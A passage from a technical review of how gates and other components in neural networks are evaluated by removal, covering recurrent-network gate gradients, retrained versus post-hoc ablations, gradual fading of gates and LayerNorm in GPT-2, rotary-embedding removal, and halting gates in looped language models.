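The training data matter at least as much as the test. Fan starts from a puzzle about how recurrent networks learn to use gates. A plain recurrent network has trouble learning from distant events because the training signal fades as it travels back through many steps. Gates are supposed to help by letting the network copy its state unchanged. But the signal that trains the gates' own weights has to travel back through the same steps.

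The derivation takes the GRU's update, $h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t$, and asks what training signal the gate $z_t$ gets. Write $\delta_t$ for the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the state $h_t$. Differentiating the update with respect to the gate gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = \delta_t \odot (h_{t-1} - \tilde{h}_t)$$

The bracket is the difference between keeping the old state and writing the new one. If the two are equal, the gate's setting has no effect and its gradient is zero. The trouble lies in $\delta_t$. The loss depends on the final state, at step $T$, so the gradient has to travel back from there one step at a time:

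$$\delta_t = J_{t+1}^{\top} J_{t+2}^{\top} \cdots J_T^{\top}\, \delta_T, \qquad J_i = \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}$$

Each matrix $J_i$ measures how much a small change in one state alters the next. The gradient with respect to the weighted sum inside the gate's sigmoid is the gradient with respect to the gate multiplied by $z_t(1 - z_t)$, which is never more than 0.25.

As a made-up example, if each $J_i$ is a single number, 0.9, and the sequence has 100 steps, the gradient at the first step is $0.9^{99}$, or about 0.00003, of its size at the last. If the gates were already at 0.99, copying alone would preserve $0.99^{99}$, or about 0.37. A well-trained gate therefore protects the gradient, but very little of the gradient needed to train it arrives while it is still untrained.

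Fan tested this on a task called temporal XOR. The first and last tokens of a sequence are each 0 or 1, with filler tokens drawn from 2 to 9 in between. The network must output whether the first and last tokens differ. Neither token alone predicts the answer better than chance, so the network must retain the first until the end. Fan trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs on 2,000 sequences, with 25 runs for each architecture and sequence length (five weight-initialization seeds crossed with five data seeds).

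When every training sequence had this form, all three architectures dropped to chance as the sequences grew longer. The plain network did so at short lengths, before the GRU and the LSTM.

Fan then changed the training data so that in 40% of the sequences the two informative tokens sat somewhere in the last ten positions. The test sequences stayed as hard as before. GRUs and LSTMs now stayed accurate at much greater lengths. The plain network still fell to near chance on long sequences, even though Fan had enlarged its state from 10 units to 24 to give it about as many weights as the gated networks.

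The proposed explanation is that the gates learn a simple rule from the short examples (copy the state across filler, write when a 0 or a 1 appears), which then works at any distance. In a GRU that Fan examined at length 100, the gates came to follow this rule. That was a single run, but two further experiments also support this explanation.

In one experiment, Fan varied the size of the final window that held the informative tokens. Very large windows worked poorly, as expected, because they bring back the long distances. Very small ones also worked poorly, plausibly because they contain too little filler to practise copying across. The other experiment used two pairs of informative tokens, only one of which appeared in short examples. Accuracy improved on the other pair too, but less than when both pairs had short examples. Copying across the shared filler seems to carry over, while recognising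 a new informative token has to be learned separately.

At a length where every network fails without short examples, the result of a retrained ablation would depend on the training set. With the first set, which lacks short examples, the gated and ungated networks both score at chance, so $L_{00} - L_{11}$ is about zero and the gate appears useless. With the second set, which includes them, the difference is large, even though the gated architectures and the test are the same. A retrained ablation therefore measures how much a gate helps with a given training set, and a null result may only mean that the gate did not learn its function.

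Fan's comparison also has limits. The task is artificial, and short examples may help partly because they are easier, as in any training that starts with easy cases. Fan acknowledges that length and difficulty are hard to separate outside a controlled task.

"Ungated" networks can treat their old state in different ways. A plain recurrent network overwrites its state at every step, like a GRU whose update gate $z$ is stuck at 0 and whose other gate, which controls how much of the old state goes into the new content, is stuck at 1. In contrast, the LSTM without a forget gate in Greff and colleagues' study never lets its memory fade. Fan's comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of having a copying path from the effect of learning when to use it. A third network with $z$ fixed at, say, 0.9 would help to separate them.

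### Removing one gate of several

Gates that work together raise a further problem, because taking one out can alter how the rest of the network trains. Lin, Stippel and colleagues (2026), in *PERSIST*, built a network that finds the frames where a video passes from one continuous shot to the next. Flashes, camera shake and text overlays tend to cause false alarms. The network has three gates, each of which tests for one symptom of a false alarm:

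- the change gate opens when there is strong evidence of a cut near the frame;
- the transient gate opens when the picture jumps but the network's smoother summary of the video moves less;
- the return gate opens when that summary is soon back where it was.

The three tests use thresholds fixed by hand, but the signals they check come from trained weights. The network multiplies the three resulting values, so the product is high only when all three symptoms are present. The product is mainly used in training, where it adds a penalty for treating a suspicious frame as a cut. In the finished network, it adjusts the score only slightly.

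Lin and colleagues ablated each gate by holding it at 1 and retraining the network, with three seeds per design. They set each detector's threshold so that all detectors found the same share of true transitions, then counted false alarms. On real footage, the full network averaged 2,207 false alarms. Retraining without the transient gate added 135, and without the return gate, 86. If the two effects were independent, removing both gates should have added about 221, but it added 101.

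Their explanation is that removing one gate changes what the others have to learn. This can happen through the training penalty. When the return gate is held at 1, it can no longer lower the penalty on frames where the summary doesn't return. The penalty then weighs more heavily on those frames, and the rest of the network trains against a different target.

I wouldn't lean hard on the exact numbers, though.

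The standard deviation of the false-alarm count between seeds was roughly 65 to 120 for the same design, so the gap between 135 and 101 could easily be chance. Each removal made things worse on all three seeds, but a removal with no effect would do so by chance one time in eight. The effects of removing factors from a product generally don't add up even when every weight is frozen, so effects that don't add up aren't proof of relearning either.

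In the trained network, the return gate stays between 0.978 and 0.982 on at least nine frames in ten, so holding it at 1 would change very little. Yet networks trained without the gate raised more false alarms on every seed. If that isn't chance, the gate reduced false alarms by affecting how the network trained.

### Other differences between the two networks

A retrained comparison is only as good as the match between its two arms, and a gate tends to bring other changes with it.

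The simplest is size, since a gate adds weights and a larger network usually does better. Qiu and colleagues gave some ungated models more heads or experts, as in the table above. In a second set of models, with 1.7 billion weights, they narrowed another layer of the gated version until it had as many weights as the ungated one. Greff and colleagues deliberately didn't equalise the number of weights. They argued that different designs use their weights differently, so forcing the totals to match can bias the result, and they let the search choose a size for each variant.

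Tuning can matter more than size. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and in the LSTM experiments it accounted for more than two-thirds of the variation in test performance. A study that tunes the learning rate for one arm only may end up measuring the tuning. The 48-layer models of Qiu and colleagues show how far this can go:

| Learning rate | Perplexity without gate | Perplexity with gate | Difference |
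|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 7.421 | 7.288 | 0.133 |
| 0.008 | 9.195 | 7.325 | 1.870 |

The gate looks fourteen times as valuable at the higher learning rate, mostly because the ungated model trains badly there. Comparing each design at its own best rate puts the gate's benefit at 0.133. Most of these experiments used settings that suited the ungated model, so any bias probably ran against the gate. Tolerance of high learning rates is still a benefit. In a longer run with larger batches, the ungated model failed to train at a rate of 0.008, while the gated model reached its best result there. Fan used a single learning rate for all three architectures on the binary task, so the plain network might have done somewhat better with its own rate.

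Results from too few random seeds can mislead. When Lin and colleagues removed all three gates and retrained, the F1 score (a measure that combines false alarms and missed cuts) on their main test set fell by 0.010 with one seed and rose by 0.005 and 0.002 with the other two. With only one seed, they could have reported either a drop or a gain. They paired the runs by seed, which shows whether an effect keeps its sign, but three pairs are very few.

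Retraining can also change how readily a detector reports a cut. A detector that reports fewer cuts of any kind will have fewer false alarms for that reason alone, so Lin and colleagues compared their detectors when each found the same share of true transitions.

The hardest confound to remove is the nonlinearity that the gate adds. In an ordinary attention head, the value and output projections are both linear, with only an average between them, so they can be combined into a single linear step. An input-dependent gate between them is nonlinear, which lets the layer compute more. The improvement might therefore have little to do with controlling what passes through the gate.

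Qiu and colleagues replaced the gate with other operations. Rescaling each head's output to a standard size, which adds almost no weights, lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.847, two-thirds of the improvement from the best gate. Passing the output through SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, achieved about a fifth of that improvement. If they had only compared networks with and without the gate, they would have credited gating with a gain that a simpler operation can largely provide.

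They also trained a gate whose values were the same for every input, and perplexity fell to 5.917. They think added nonlinearity is the likely reason, but it can't be, because multiplying by a constant is linear. The output projection could absorb the constant, just as $w$ absorbed the constant gate in the earlier example, so the gate doesn't let the layer compute anything new. The gain must come from either a change in how training proceeds or chance, and one run per design isn't enough to tell which.

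The opposite error is to credit another part with what the gate does. SwitchHead, an attention design, uses a sigmoid gate to choose among several experts. Qiu and colleagues retrained it with a single expert, which left nothing to choose, and much of its gain remained. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute all of the gain to the choice among experts.

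## How does removing a gate after training differ from never having had it?

Few studies remove the same gate both after training and before it. Yang and colleagues did so in small transformers, and they also tried intermediate methods, such as fading a gate out during training. On one of their tasks, post-hoc removal and retrained ablation gave almost the same result. A network of this design can do that task without the gate, but a reader who saw only those two results would have reason to think it can't.

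### The gates and the tasks

As described earlier, each attention head adds two gated terms to its scores, a positional bias and a content term. The positional bias depends on the distance between two tokens and comes from a table of learned numbers, with one shared entry for all distances beyond a maximum. If the entry for "one position back" is large, the head tends to attend to the preceding token, whatever that token is. The content term measures how similar the two tokens' embeddings are, meaning the vectors that represent them before the first layer. When both gates are 0, the head computes ordinary attention.

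In associative recall, the network receives pairs of keys and values, followed by a single key, and must output the matching value. Transformers commonly solve such tasks in two steps. One head copies each token's predecessor into its position, so that each value's position also contains its key. A later head then attends to the value whose key matches. A bias towards the preceding position makes the first step easy. Markov induction similarly requires the network to output the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. In the linear regression task, the network receives inputs and outputs of a random linear function and predicts the output for a new input.

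The standard network has two layers, four heads in each, and about 35,000 weights. It trains for 3,600 steps.

On associative recall, only the positional gates matter. Zeroing the content gates of a trained network lowered accuracy from 0.794 to 0.791, while zeroing the positional gates reduced it to 0.073, close to chance.

### Two matching numbers

Networks with freely learned gates that stay on averaged 0.772 accuracy on associative recall over five seeds. The table gives the accuracy of networks whose gates reached zero in different ways.

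| Gates during training | Accuracy with the gates at 0 |
|---|---|
| Learned freely, then zeroed | 0.095 ± 0.009 |
| At 0 throughout | 0.091 ± 0.012 |
| At 0.5 for 600 steps, faded to 0 over the next 450, then at 0 | 0.734 ± 0.028 |
| At 0.5, then switched to 0 at step 1,050 | 0.293 ± 0.128 |
| At 0.5, then switched to 0 at step 600 | 0.097 ± 0.020 |
| Learned freely, then zeroed and trained for 2,550 more steps | 0.178 ± 0.035 |

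The first row is post-hoc removal, and it shows that the trained networks depended on their positional bias. The second row is retrained ablation, and it shows that 3,600 steps of training without the bias don't produce recall. The two scores are similar because networks that have lost their way of doing recall and networks that never learned recall both score near the floor for this task.

In the identity that relates the two tests, with accuracy in place of loss, the post-hoc drop is 0.677 and the retrained drop is 0.681. The difference, which is meant to reveal co-adaptation, is −0.004, even though the freely trained networks had certainly adjusted to their gates. It is near zero because networks trained without the gate did no better than networks that had the gate removed after training.

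The third row shows why the two matching numbers are misleading. Once its gates reach zero, a faded network performs the same calculation as one trained with gates at zero throughout, with the same number of weights but different values. So this design can do recall without any positional bias, but training from scratch failed to find weights that do. The bias was needed during training, at least with this recipe, but removing it from the finished network lowers accuracy by only about 0.04.

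This rules out the claim that every network of this design needs its gates, though the freely trained networks did need theirs.

A larger model with four layers and about 265,000 weights behaved the same way over three seeds. With the gates at zero, its accuracy was 0.102 after free training, 0.102 after training at zero throughout, and 0.731 after a fade. Turning the gates back on lowered the faded networks' accuracy to 0.694 in the small model and 0.432 in the large one, so these networks had adjusted to the gates' absence.

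Fading also worked on Markov induction. With the gates at zero, faded networks scored 0.830, 0.920 and 0.969 at three different rates of token repetition, while the scores of freely trained networks collapsed, most severely where repeats were rare.

### Gradual and abrupt removal

The comparison at step 600 isolates the effect of the fade well. Both schedules hold the gates at 0.5 until then. One drops them to zero immediately, trains for 3,000 steps without them, and ends at 0.097. The other lowers them to zero over 450 steps, trains for only 2,550 steps without them, and ends at 0.734. Having the gate early in training is therefore not enough, even when followed by many steps without it.

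Starting the fade anywhere between steps 400 and 800 made little difference, with accuracies from 0.734 to 0.754. Three smooth shapes of fade also did about equally well (0.749 to 0.764), but lowering the gates in two jumps gave only 0.212. Another curve, which was concave, worked on some seeds but not others.

Training for longer after post-hoc removal doesn't substitute for a fade either. The networks in the last row of the table trained for 6,150 steps in total, and when Yang and colleagues turned their gates back on, accuracy returned to 0.619. Over the 2,550 extra steps, the networks had kept most of their old, gate-dependent way of doing recall and learned very little to replace it.

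### When training without the gate works

Linear regression gives a different pattern. Removing the gates after training nearly doubled the loss, but training without them would have avoided about 90 per cent of that increase, as the loss identity showed earlier. These networks had come to rely on a positional bias that the task barely requires.

Fading brought the loss to 0.0646, slightly better than the 0.0656 with the gates left on, though with three seeds a gap of 0.001 means little. Fading had little room to improve the loss because training at zero already worked.

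Removing the gate after training makes it look important for both linear regression and recall. But when the network is trained without the gate from the start, it can learn another solution for linear regression, though apparently not for recall.

### Does training follow a moving solution?

Yang and colleagues explain the fade as tracking. Let $\mathcal{L}(\theta, g)$ be the loss with weights $\theta$ and the gate fixed at $g$, and let $\theta^*(g)$ be the weights at the bottom of one valley of that loss. When the gate changes slightly, the bottom of the valley moves:

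$$\frac{d\theta^*}{dg} = -H^{-1}A$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, which describes the valley's curvature. $A$ is the rate at which the gradient for the weights changes as the gate changes. A training step that changes the gate by $\Delta g$ therefore shifts the bottom of the valley by about $|\Delta g|\,\lVert H^{-1}A\rVert$. If that shift is small compared with the valley's width, ordinary training keeps the weights near the bottom. Suddenly changing the gate from 0.5 to 0 may leave the weights outside the valley, on a slope that leads to a useless solution.

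Suppose a network outputs $(2g + w)x$ and the target is $2x$. If the mean of $x^2$ is 1, the loss is $(2g + w - 2)^2$, so $H = 2$, $A = 4$, and the best weight is $w = 2 - 2g$. As the gate fades from 0.5 to 0 over 450 steps, the best $w$ moves from 1 to 2, by about 0.002 per step, which training can easily follow. But a sudden switch would work just as well here, because with the gate at 0 the loss has only one minimum, at $w = 2$, and training would reach it anyway. The explanation applies only if the loss has several minima, some of them bad.

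To explain why further training failed, they propose that a freely trained network sits in a valley of the loss where the positional bias does the retrieval. With the gate at zero, the loss there is high, but the gradient may have only a small component in the direction that would build retrieval without the bias. The return to 0.619 when the gates were turned back on fits this explanation. They did not measure $H$, $A$, or that component of the gradient, so the whole account remains a hypothesis.

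One result is hard to reconcile with the explanation that the fade follows a good solution. Holding the gates at 0.5 for all 3,600 steps didn't produce recall, with an accuracy of only 0.164. The faded networks spend just 600 steps at 0.5 before their fade begins, so it's hard to see what good solution they could have found by then.

The number may be misleading, though. When the experimenters set a gate by hand, training leaves the gate's own learned value near where it started, and the standard evaluation uses that value instead of 0.5. If the starting value was different, Yang and colleagues tested these networks with a bias strength the networks had never trained with. There is some reason to suspect this mismatch, because a positional gate fixed at 0.5 shouldn't prevent learning. Training can double the entries in the table and get the same scores as with a gate of 1. A content gate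 stuck at 0.5 might do real harm, however, because the content term has no table of its own to adjust. Testing the same networks with the gates at exactly 0.5 would show whether the mismatch or the fixed gates caused the result.

In three faded runs, the gates reached zero at step 1,050, but the attention that recall requires (a head placing at least a quarter of its attention on the correct value) first appeared at step 1,500. This part of the solution formed after the fade, so the fade can't have preserved it. The fade may have preserved something earlier, such as attention to the preceding token, but the measurements don't identify what. A second sign of the solution, a drop in accuracy at zero gate when a single head is removed, first appeared at step 1,200. Snapshots were 300 steps apart, so this sign could have developed before the fade ended.

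The finding that fading works where switching fails is much better supported than the explanation. But all the evidence comes from synthetic tasks, networks of at most about 265,000 weights, and three to five seeds. The experimenters set the fading gates by hand, so the faded networks never learned their own gate values. No run faded the gates of a fully trained network, so further training after post-hoc removal might have failed because the removal was late, abrupt, or both.

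### Layer normalisation in GPT-2

Researchers have gradually removed components other than gates from much larger, fully trained networks. Their results show how the method of removal affects the outcome, but they can't show what a gate does.

Layer normalisation rescales the vector $x$ that represents a token, usually before each attention or feed-forward step:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

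where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own entries, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. The scaling depends on the input, as with many gates, but a fixed formula determines it and no trained function chooses how much to let through. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced $\sigma$ with a constant, its average over some text, which turns the layer into a linear step.

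Doing this to every layer of GPT-2 small at once permanently broke the model. Its cross-entropy loss (the logarithm of perplexity) stayed far above 20 or became NaN (not a number). Guessing evenly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8. Heimersheim then spread the removal over stages, with some fine-tuning after each one. The loss sometimes jumped to about 20 but came back down, and the best run finished at 3.000.

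Removing normalisation made the model worse, even though its loss was lower than the original model's 3.095. The new model had also had extra training on similar text, and GPT-2 reached 2.966 with the same fine-tuning and its normalisation intact. Without that control, the benefit of further training would have hidden the harm from removal. The speed of removal also mattered, since a run that disabled many of the layers together never got below 3.1.

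Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the stepwise method to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, instead faded all the layers together, by mixing each normalised vector with a plainly rescaled one:

$$g\,\frac{h}{r(h)} + (1-g)\,c\,h$$

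This is the simplest form of the formula, without the learned gains. Here $h$ is the token's vector, $r(h)$ measures its size, and $c$ is a constant matched to the layer. The experimenters lower $g$ from 1 to 0 on a fixed schedule, and no part of it is learned. The table compares losses on held-out web text.

| GPT-2 model | Fine-tuned, normalisation kept | Removed in steps | Faded out together |
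|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.531 |

Neither method is consistently better. All the normalisation layers can be removed at the same time, provided each is removed gradually. Both methods also add a term to the loss that keeps the size of the vectors steady, so gradual removal may not be the only reason they work. An early version of the stepwise method without that term worked on GPT-2 small but failed on the larger models. The harm from abrupt removal also depends on which normalisation is removed. In some of Baroni and colleagues' runs, the normalisation feeding the queries and keys could be removed from all layers at once, while the normalisation feeding the values always had to be removed step by step.

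Their models show that fine-tuning can produce a network that does nearly as well without layer normalisation. But their conclusion that it "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling" is too strong, because the original GPT-2 relies on it so heavily that removing it without fine-tuning breaks the model.

The fine-tuned networks also differ from the originals in more than the missing part. GPT-2 Medium became overconfident after the removal. Three neurons had helped regulate its confidence, but holding them at their mean values no longer affected the loss. Extra fine-tuning didn't close the small remaining gap to the control.

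Results for networks that never had normalisation depend on the training method. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) reports that training diverged for 18-layer translation models under two methods that leave normalisation out. Training also diverged under a third method that kept normalisation, so its absence can't be the whole explanation. Kanavalau and colleagues trained small models of 1 to 30 million weights from scratch, fading normalisation out during training. Removing every normalisation layer this way raised the final loss by only 0.8 to 1.8 per cent. Most of those figures average six seeds, but one excludes an outlier run.

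They also found that the last normalisation layer has an effect that occurs only during training. Without the layer, a network can lower its loss on tokens it already predicts correctly by making its outputs larger, and the outputs keep growing. With the layer in place, rescaling the final vector doesn't change the outputs, so enlarging it can't lower the loss. Removing the layer after training, with the weights frozen, can't detect this kind of effect because the outputs grow only while the weights are being updated.

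### Positional embeddings

Most current language models mark word order with rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. The rotations are fixed in advance, so they aren't gates, but they make the attention score between two tokens depend on the distance between them, as Yang and colleagues' positional bias does.

In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with about half a billion weights for 16,000 steps and dropped its rotary positional embeddings at different points.

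| Rotations dropped | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| Never | 21.72 |
| At step 14,000 | 21.73 |
| At step 8,000 | 22.42 |
| From the start | 23.77 |

The model that lost its rotations at step 14,000 matched the final perplexity of the model that kept them, and finished two points lower than the model that never had them. The rotations evidently helped mostly during training. Final perplexities don't show how much the removal hurt the model at first. The last 2,000 steps, after the removal, also used a higher peak learning rate than ordinary training, so the match between the first two models is slightly less exact than it looks.

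Gelberg and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why training starts slowly without positional information. If a sequence repeats one token and the attention scores contain no positional information, every head spreads its attention evenly, and the gradients for the query and key weights are exactly zero. Real text contains different tokens, but their randomly initialised embeddings are close to one another, and the paper proves that this keeps attention and its gradients close to the uniform case. For recall, Yang and colleagues similarly suggest that without the bias, the heads get too weak a signal early in training about where to attend.

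The rotations were removed all at once, and the model still recovered with further training. Such a recovery can depend on the settings. In tests on a 360-million-weight model, training after the removal reached a loss of 2.530 at one learning rate but only 6.334 at a rate about three times higher. Normalising the queries and keys lowered the loss at the higher rate to 2.496. Someone who had tried only the higher rate without normalisation would have concluded that the model couldn't recover.

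The method also matched or slightly improved average benchmark scores in models of 360 million and 1.7 billion weights that other groups had already trained. Unlike the GPT-2 studies, this comparison didn't control for the extra training, which the original models didn't get. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), which describes the training of a 120-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, used the same procedure during an earlier 9-billion-weight stage. It recommends removing the rotations before the final phase of training, while the weights can still adapt.

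Abrupt removal ruined GPT-2 when applied to every normalisation layer, and it ruined recall in Yang and colleagues' networks, but a large language model recovered after abruptly losing its rotations. One difference is that a language model trained without rotations from the start learns fairly well. This fits Yang and colleagues' prediction that fading out a component should help most where training without it fails. With so few cases and such different networks, the fit could easily be a coincidence.

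*Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (Shi, Yin and Li, 2026) reports a pattern close to the one in linear regression when part of the rotations is removed. The original models have 380 million weights, and their rotations turn at 32 different speeds. Cancelling two of the speeds after training lowered a retrieval score by about six points, from 27.72 to 21.57. Models trained without those two speeds scored 30.24, about half a point below the 30.78 of models trained with them. The baselines differ slightly because the retrained models, with or without the two speeds, also lacked all the slower ones.

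### The four combinations

Removing a gate after training may or may not harm performance, and neither may retraining the network without it, which gives four possible outcomes. "Harm" means a loss of performance larger than the variation between seeds when the gate is replaced by a stated value. Yang and colleagues' networks include an example of each outcome, though the example with a faded gate is a loose fit because that gate is already at zero when training ends.

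| Removed after training | Never there | Reading | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Harm | The trained network depends on the gate, and this recipe does worse without it. A network that trained with the gate for a while may still be able to lose it. | Positional gate on recall: 0.772 falls to 0.095 after removal; 0.091 without it throughout |
| Harm | Little or no harm | The other weights adjusted to the gate, but training can find another solution that doesn't use it. | Linear regression: loss rises from 0.0656 to 0.1296 after removal; 0.0722 without the gates throughout |
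| No harm | Harm | The gate helped training reach a good solution, and the finished network no longer relies on it. | Faded gates on recall: 0.734 at zero; 0.091 without them throughout |
| No harm | No harm | The gate makes no detectable difference on this task, or other parts can do its work in both cases. | Content gate on recall: 0.794 becomes 0.791 after removal; 0.783 without it throughout |

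## How does a gate change the rest of the network during training?

Yang and colleagues' faded networks could do recall without their gates only because the gates had acted on them earlier in training, but the experiments don't show what the gates did. Halting gates are easier to study because their output appears in the training loss, so the loss formula shows how they affect the other weights.

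### One number with two uses

As described earlier, a halting gate's outputs $e_t$ give a looped network a probability $q_t(x) = e_t \prod_{j<t}(1-e_j)$ of stopping after loop $t$ on input $x$, with whatever remains going to the last loop, $T$. At inference the network stops once the running total reaches a threshold. In training it never stops early. It runs all $T$ loops, makes a prediction after each one, and Popescu and colleagues train network and gate together on the loss

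$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t(x)\,\ell_t(x) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,\pi\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\phi$ for the gate's weights, and $\ell_t$ for the loss of the prediction after loop $t$. The KL term is zero when $q$ equals a chosen prior distribution $\pi$, and grows as $q$ differs more from $\pi$. $\beta$ sets the weight of this term.

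If the gate's values are held fixed, the gradient for the network's weights is $\sum_t q_t \nabla_\theta \ell_t$, so the training signal from the prediction after loop $t$ is weighted by $q_t$. With the stopping probabilities from the earlier example (0.2, 0.4, 0.36 and 0.04), the prediction after the second loop gets ten times the weight of the one after the fourth. A network trained only on such inputs would get very little training to give a good answer after the fourth loop.

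Now hold the losses fixed and ask how training moves the gate. Let $C_t$ be the average loss if the network carries on past loop $t$, with later loops weighted by their chances of being the stopping point. Leaving out the KL term,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_t} = (\ell_t - C_t)\prod_{j<t}(1-e_j)$$

Training therefore raises $e_t$ when stopping now gives a lower loss than continuing. This is sensible for a stopping rule, but each change to $e_t$ also changes how much each loop's prediction trains the network.

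The two effects can reinforce each other, as Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. Without a KL term or something similar, the gate shifts probability towards deeper loops because they usually predict better. Those loops then receive more training and improve further, so the gate gives them still more probability, until nearly all of it is on the last loop.

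The KL term holds this back, and $\beta$ determines by how much. For a single input with known losses, the best choice of $q$ is

$$q_t \propto \pi_t\, e^{-\ell_t/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, lowering one loop's loss by 0.1 multiplies its weight relative to the other loops by about 2.7. With $\beta = 0.01$, the same change multiplies it by about 22,000. A small $\beta$ thus lets the gate concentrate training on a single loop, while a very large one ties $q$ to the prior and leaves the gate almost no influence on training. (A real gate can't match this formula exactly, because it has to estimate the losses from the network's state without seeing the answer.)

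### Training without the gate

To separate the two uses, Popescu and colleagues also trained networks with no gate at all. They replaced $q_t(x)$ with fixed weights that are the same for every input:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fixed}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi_t\,\ell_t(x)\Big]$$

Uniform weights are the same for every loop, while geometric weights favour early loops. With six loops, the geometric version that worked best gives the first five loops weights of 0.30, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.07, and the last loop gets the remaining 0.17.

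Nothing in such a network determines when to stop, so a simple stopping rule was added. Some rules stop the network when it is confident, for example when its top answer outscores the runner-up by a set margin. Others stop it when another loop barely changes the prediction or the internal state. These rules were added after training, so they can't have influenced the weights.

The main task, MANO, is arithmetic modulo 23 on expressions of up to ten operations, with each operator written before its operands. For example, "+ × 3 5 9" means 3 × 5 + 9, which is 24, so the answer modulo 23 is 1. The network applies a block of four layers up to six times. Some versions of the network have a gate, which is either a single linear step or an MLP, a small network of two layers.

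The table gives the lowest average number of loops at which each combination reached a given accuracy.

| Loss weights in training | Stopping rule | 95% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, geometric | Confidence margin | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| From a linear gate, geometric prior | The gate | 2.80 | Not reached | Not reached |
| From an MLP gate, geometric prior | The gate | 3.58 | Not reached | Not reached |
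| Fixed, uniform | Confidence margin | 2.19 | 2.66 | Not reached |
| From a linear gate, uniform prior | The gate | 4.49 | 4.49 | Not reached |
| From an MLP gate, uniform prior | The gate | 4.30 | Not reached | Not reached |

The comparison slightly favours the gates, because each type of gate uses its best $\beta$, while the networks without gates all use the same margin rule. Even so, the networks without gates needed about half as many loops as the gated ones, or fewer, to reach 95%.

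Popescu and colleagues ran three seeds, but some of the averages probably cover fewer. When they stopped the geometric network without a gate at the same loop for every input, it reached 95% after 2.50 loops on average. Three whole numbers can't average 2.50, so at least one seed seems never to have reached 95%, and the other averages may also leave out seeds that failed. The ordering is probably still right, because the gap between 1.38 and 2.80 is several times either figure's reported spread (0.16 and 0.30).

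The figure of 2.50 also shows that the advantage can't come only from a better stopping rule. Without any adaptive stopping, the network trained without a gate reached 95% in about as many loops as the linear gate's network needed with its gate.

On an easier task, deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, every version scored about 99% or higher. Networks without gates needed 1.2 to 1.3 loops with a confidence rule, while linear gates needed 1.4 to 1.8 and MLP gates about 2.3. Training with a gate therefore increased the number of loops on this task but barely reduced accuracy.

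### The gate or the network?

The most direct way to check whether a gate changed the rest of the network during training is to ignore every stopping rule and run all six loops. Popescu and colleagues report this test for one pair of MANO networks with geometric weights. The network trained without a gate scored 100.0%, and the one trained with a gate scored 76.1%. Neither score used a gate at inference, so the 24-point gap comes from the weights that training with the gate produced.

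When the gate was allowed to stop the second network, the network scored 75.4% after an average of 1.59 loops. Stopping early saved more than four of the six loops and lowered accuracy by less than one point, so the gate worked rather well as a stopping rule. Someone who saw only the 75.4% would probably blame the gate for stopping too early.

The 24-point gap is probably near the top of the range, though. It comes from a single pair of networks, and the gated one used $\beta = 0.1$, the highest value tried with this prior. The networks in the table, which use the best $\beta$ for each gate, did reach 95%. But none of those with geometric weights reached 98%, even at a threshold of 1, which in effect runs every loop. With the uniform prior, a linear gate reached 98%. So the harm varies a lot with the settings.

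The gates had also learned something about difficulty, since they gave longer expressions a higher probability of a late exit, as they should. But the later loops often still didn't produce the right answer.

Gate refitting is another way to test this. Popescu and colleagues froze trained networks and fitted new linear and MLP gates to them. On a network trained without a gate, the new gates came close to full accuracy with far fewer loops. On networks trained with a gate, the new gates did about as well as the original but no better.

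A gate can only select among the answers that the loops produce. If all six loops get an expression wrong, stopping at a different one doesn't help. The same refitting procedure worked on the network trained without a gate, so the poor refit on the jointly trained network is mainly due to the intermediate states that joint training produced, rather than a failure of the fitting. Replacing a linear gate with an MLP doesn't fix those states.

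These experiments don't identify which part of joint training causes the damage. The gate changes the average weight on each loop and varies the weights from input to input. Because $q$ depends on the network's internal states, the gradient also runs back through the gate into the network, so training can lower the loss by changing those states to suit the gate. The effect of $\beta$ is also puzzling, because the gated loss approaches the fixed-weight loss as $\beta$ grows, so one would expect the highest $\beta$ to do the least harm. Training a network with fixed weights equal to the gate's average $q$ would help identify the cause, as would blocking the gradient through the gate.

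Unsuitable training weights can lower accuracy even without a gate. When Popescu and colleagues made the fixed geometric weights steeper, the best accuracy fell. In their steepest version, the first loop gets a weight of 0.7 and the last about 0.002. The results show that a distribution that works for choosing exits may work badly as a set of training weights. They are therefore not an argument against halting gates in general, and Popescu and colleagues don't present them as one.

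### Ouro

Ouro is a family of looped language models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights. Zhu and colleagues trained the released versions with up to four loops per token. They first trained the gate together with the network during pre-training, using a loss like the one above with a uniform prior. They then froze the network and trained the gate alone, which is gate refitting on a large scale.

The refitted gate learns from a label for each token. If $I$ is the amount by which another loop lowers the loss (or zero if it doesn't), the label for carrying on is

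$$w = \sigma\big(50\,(I - 0.005)\big)$$

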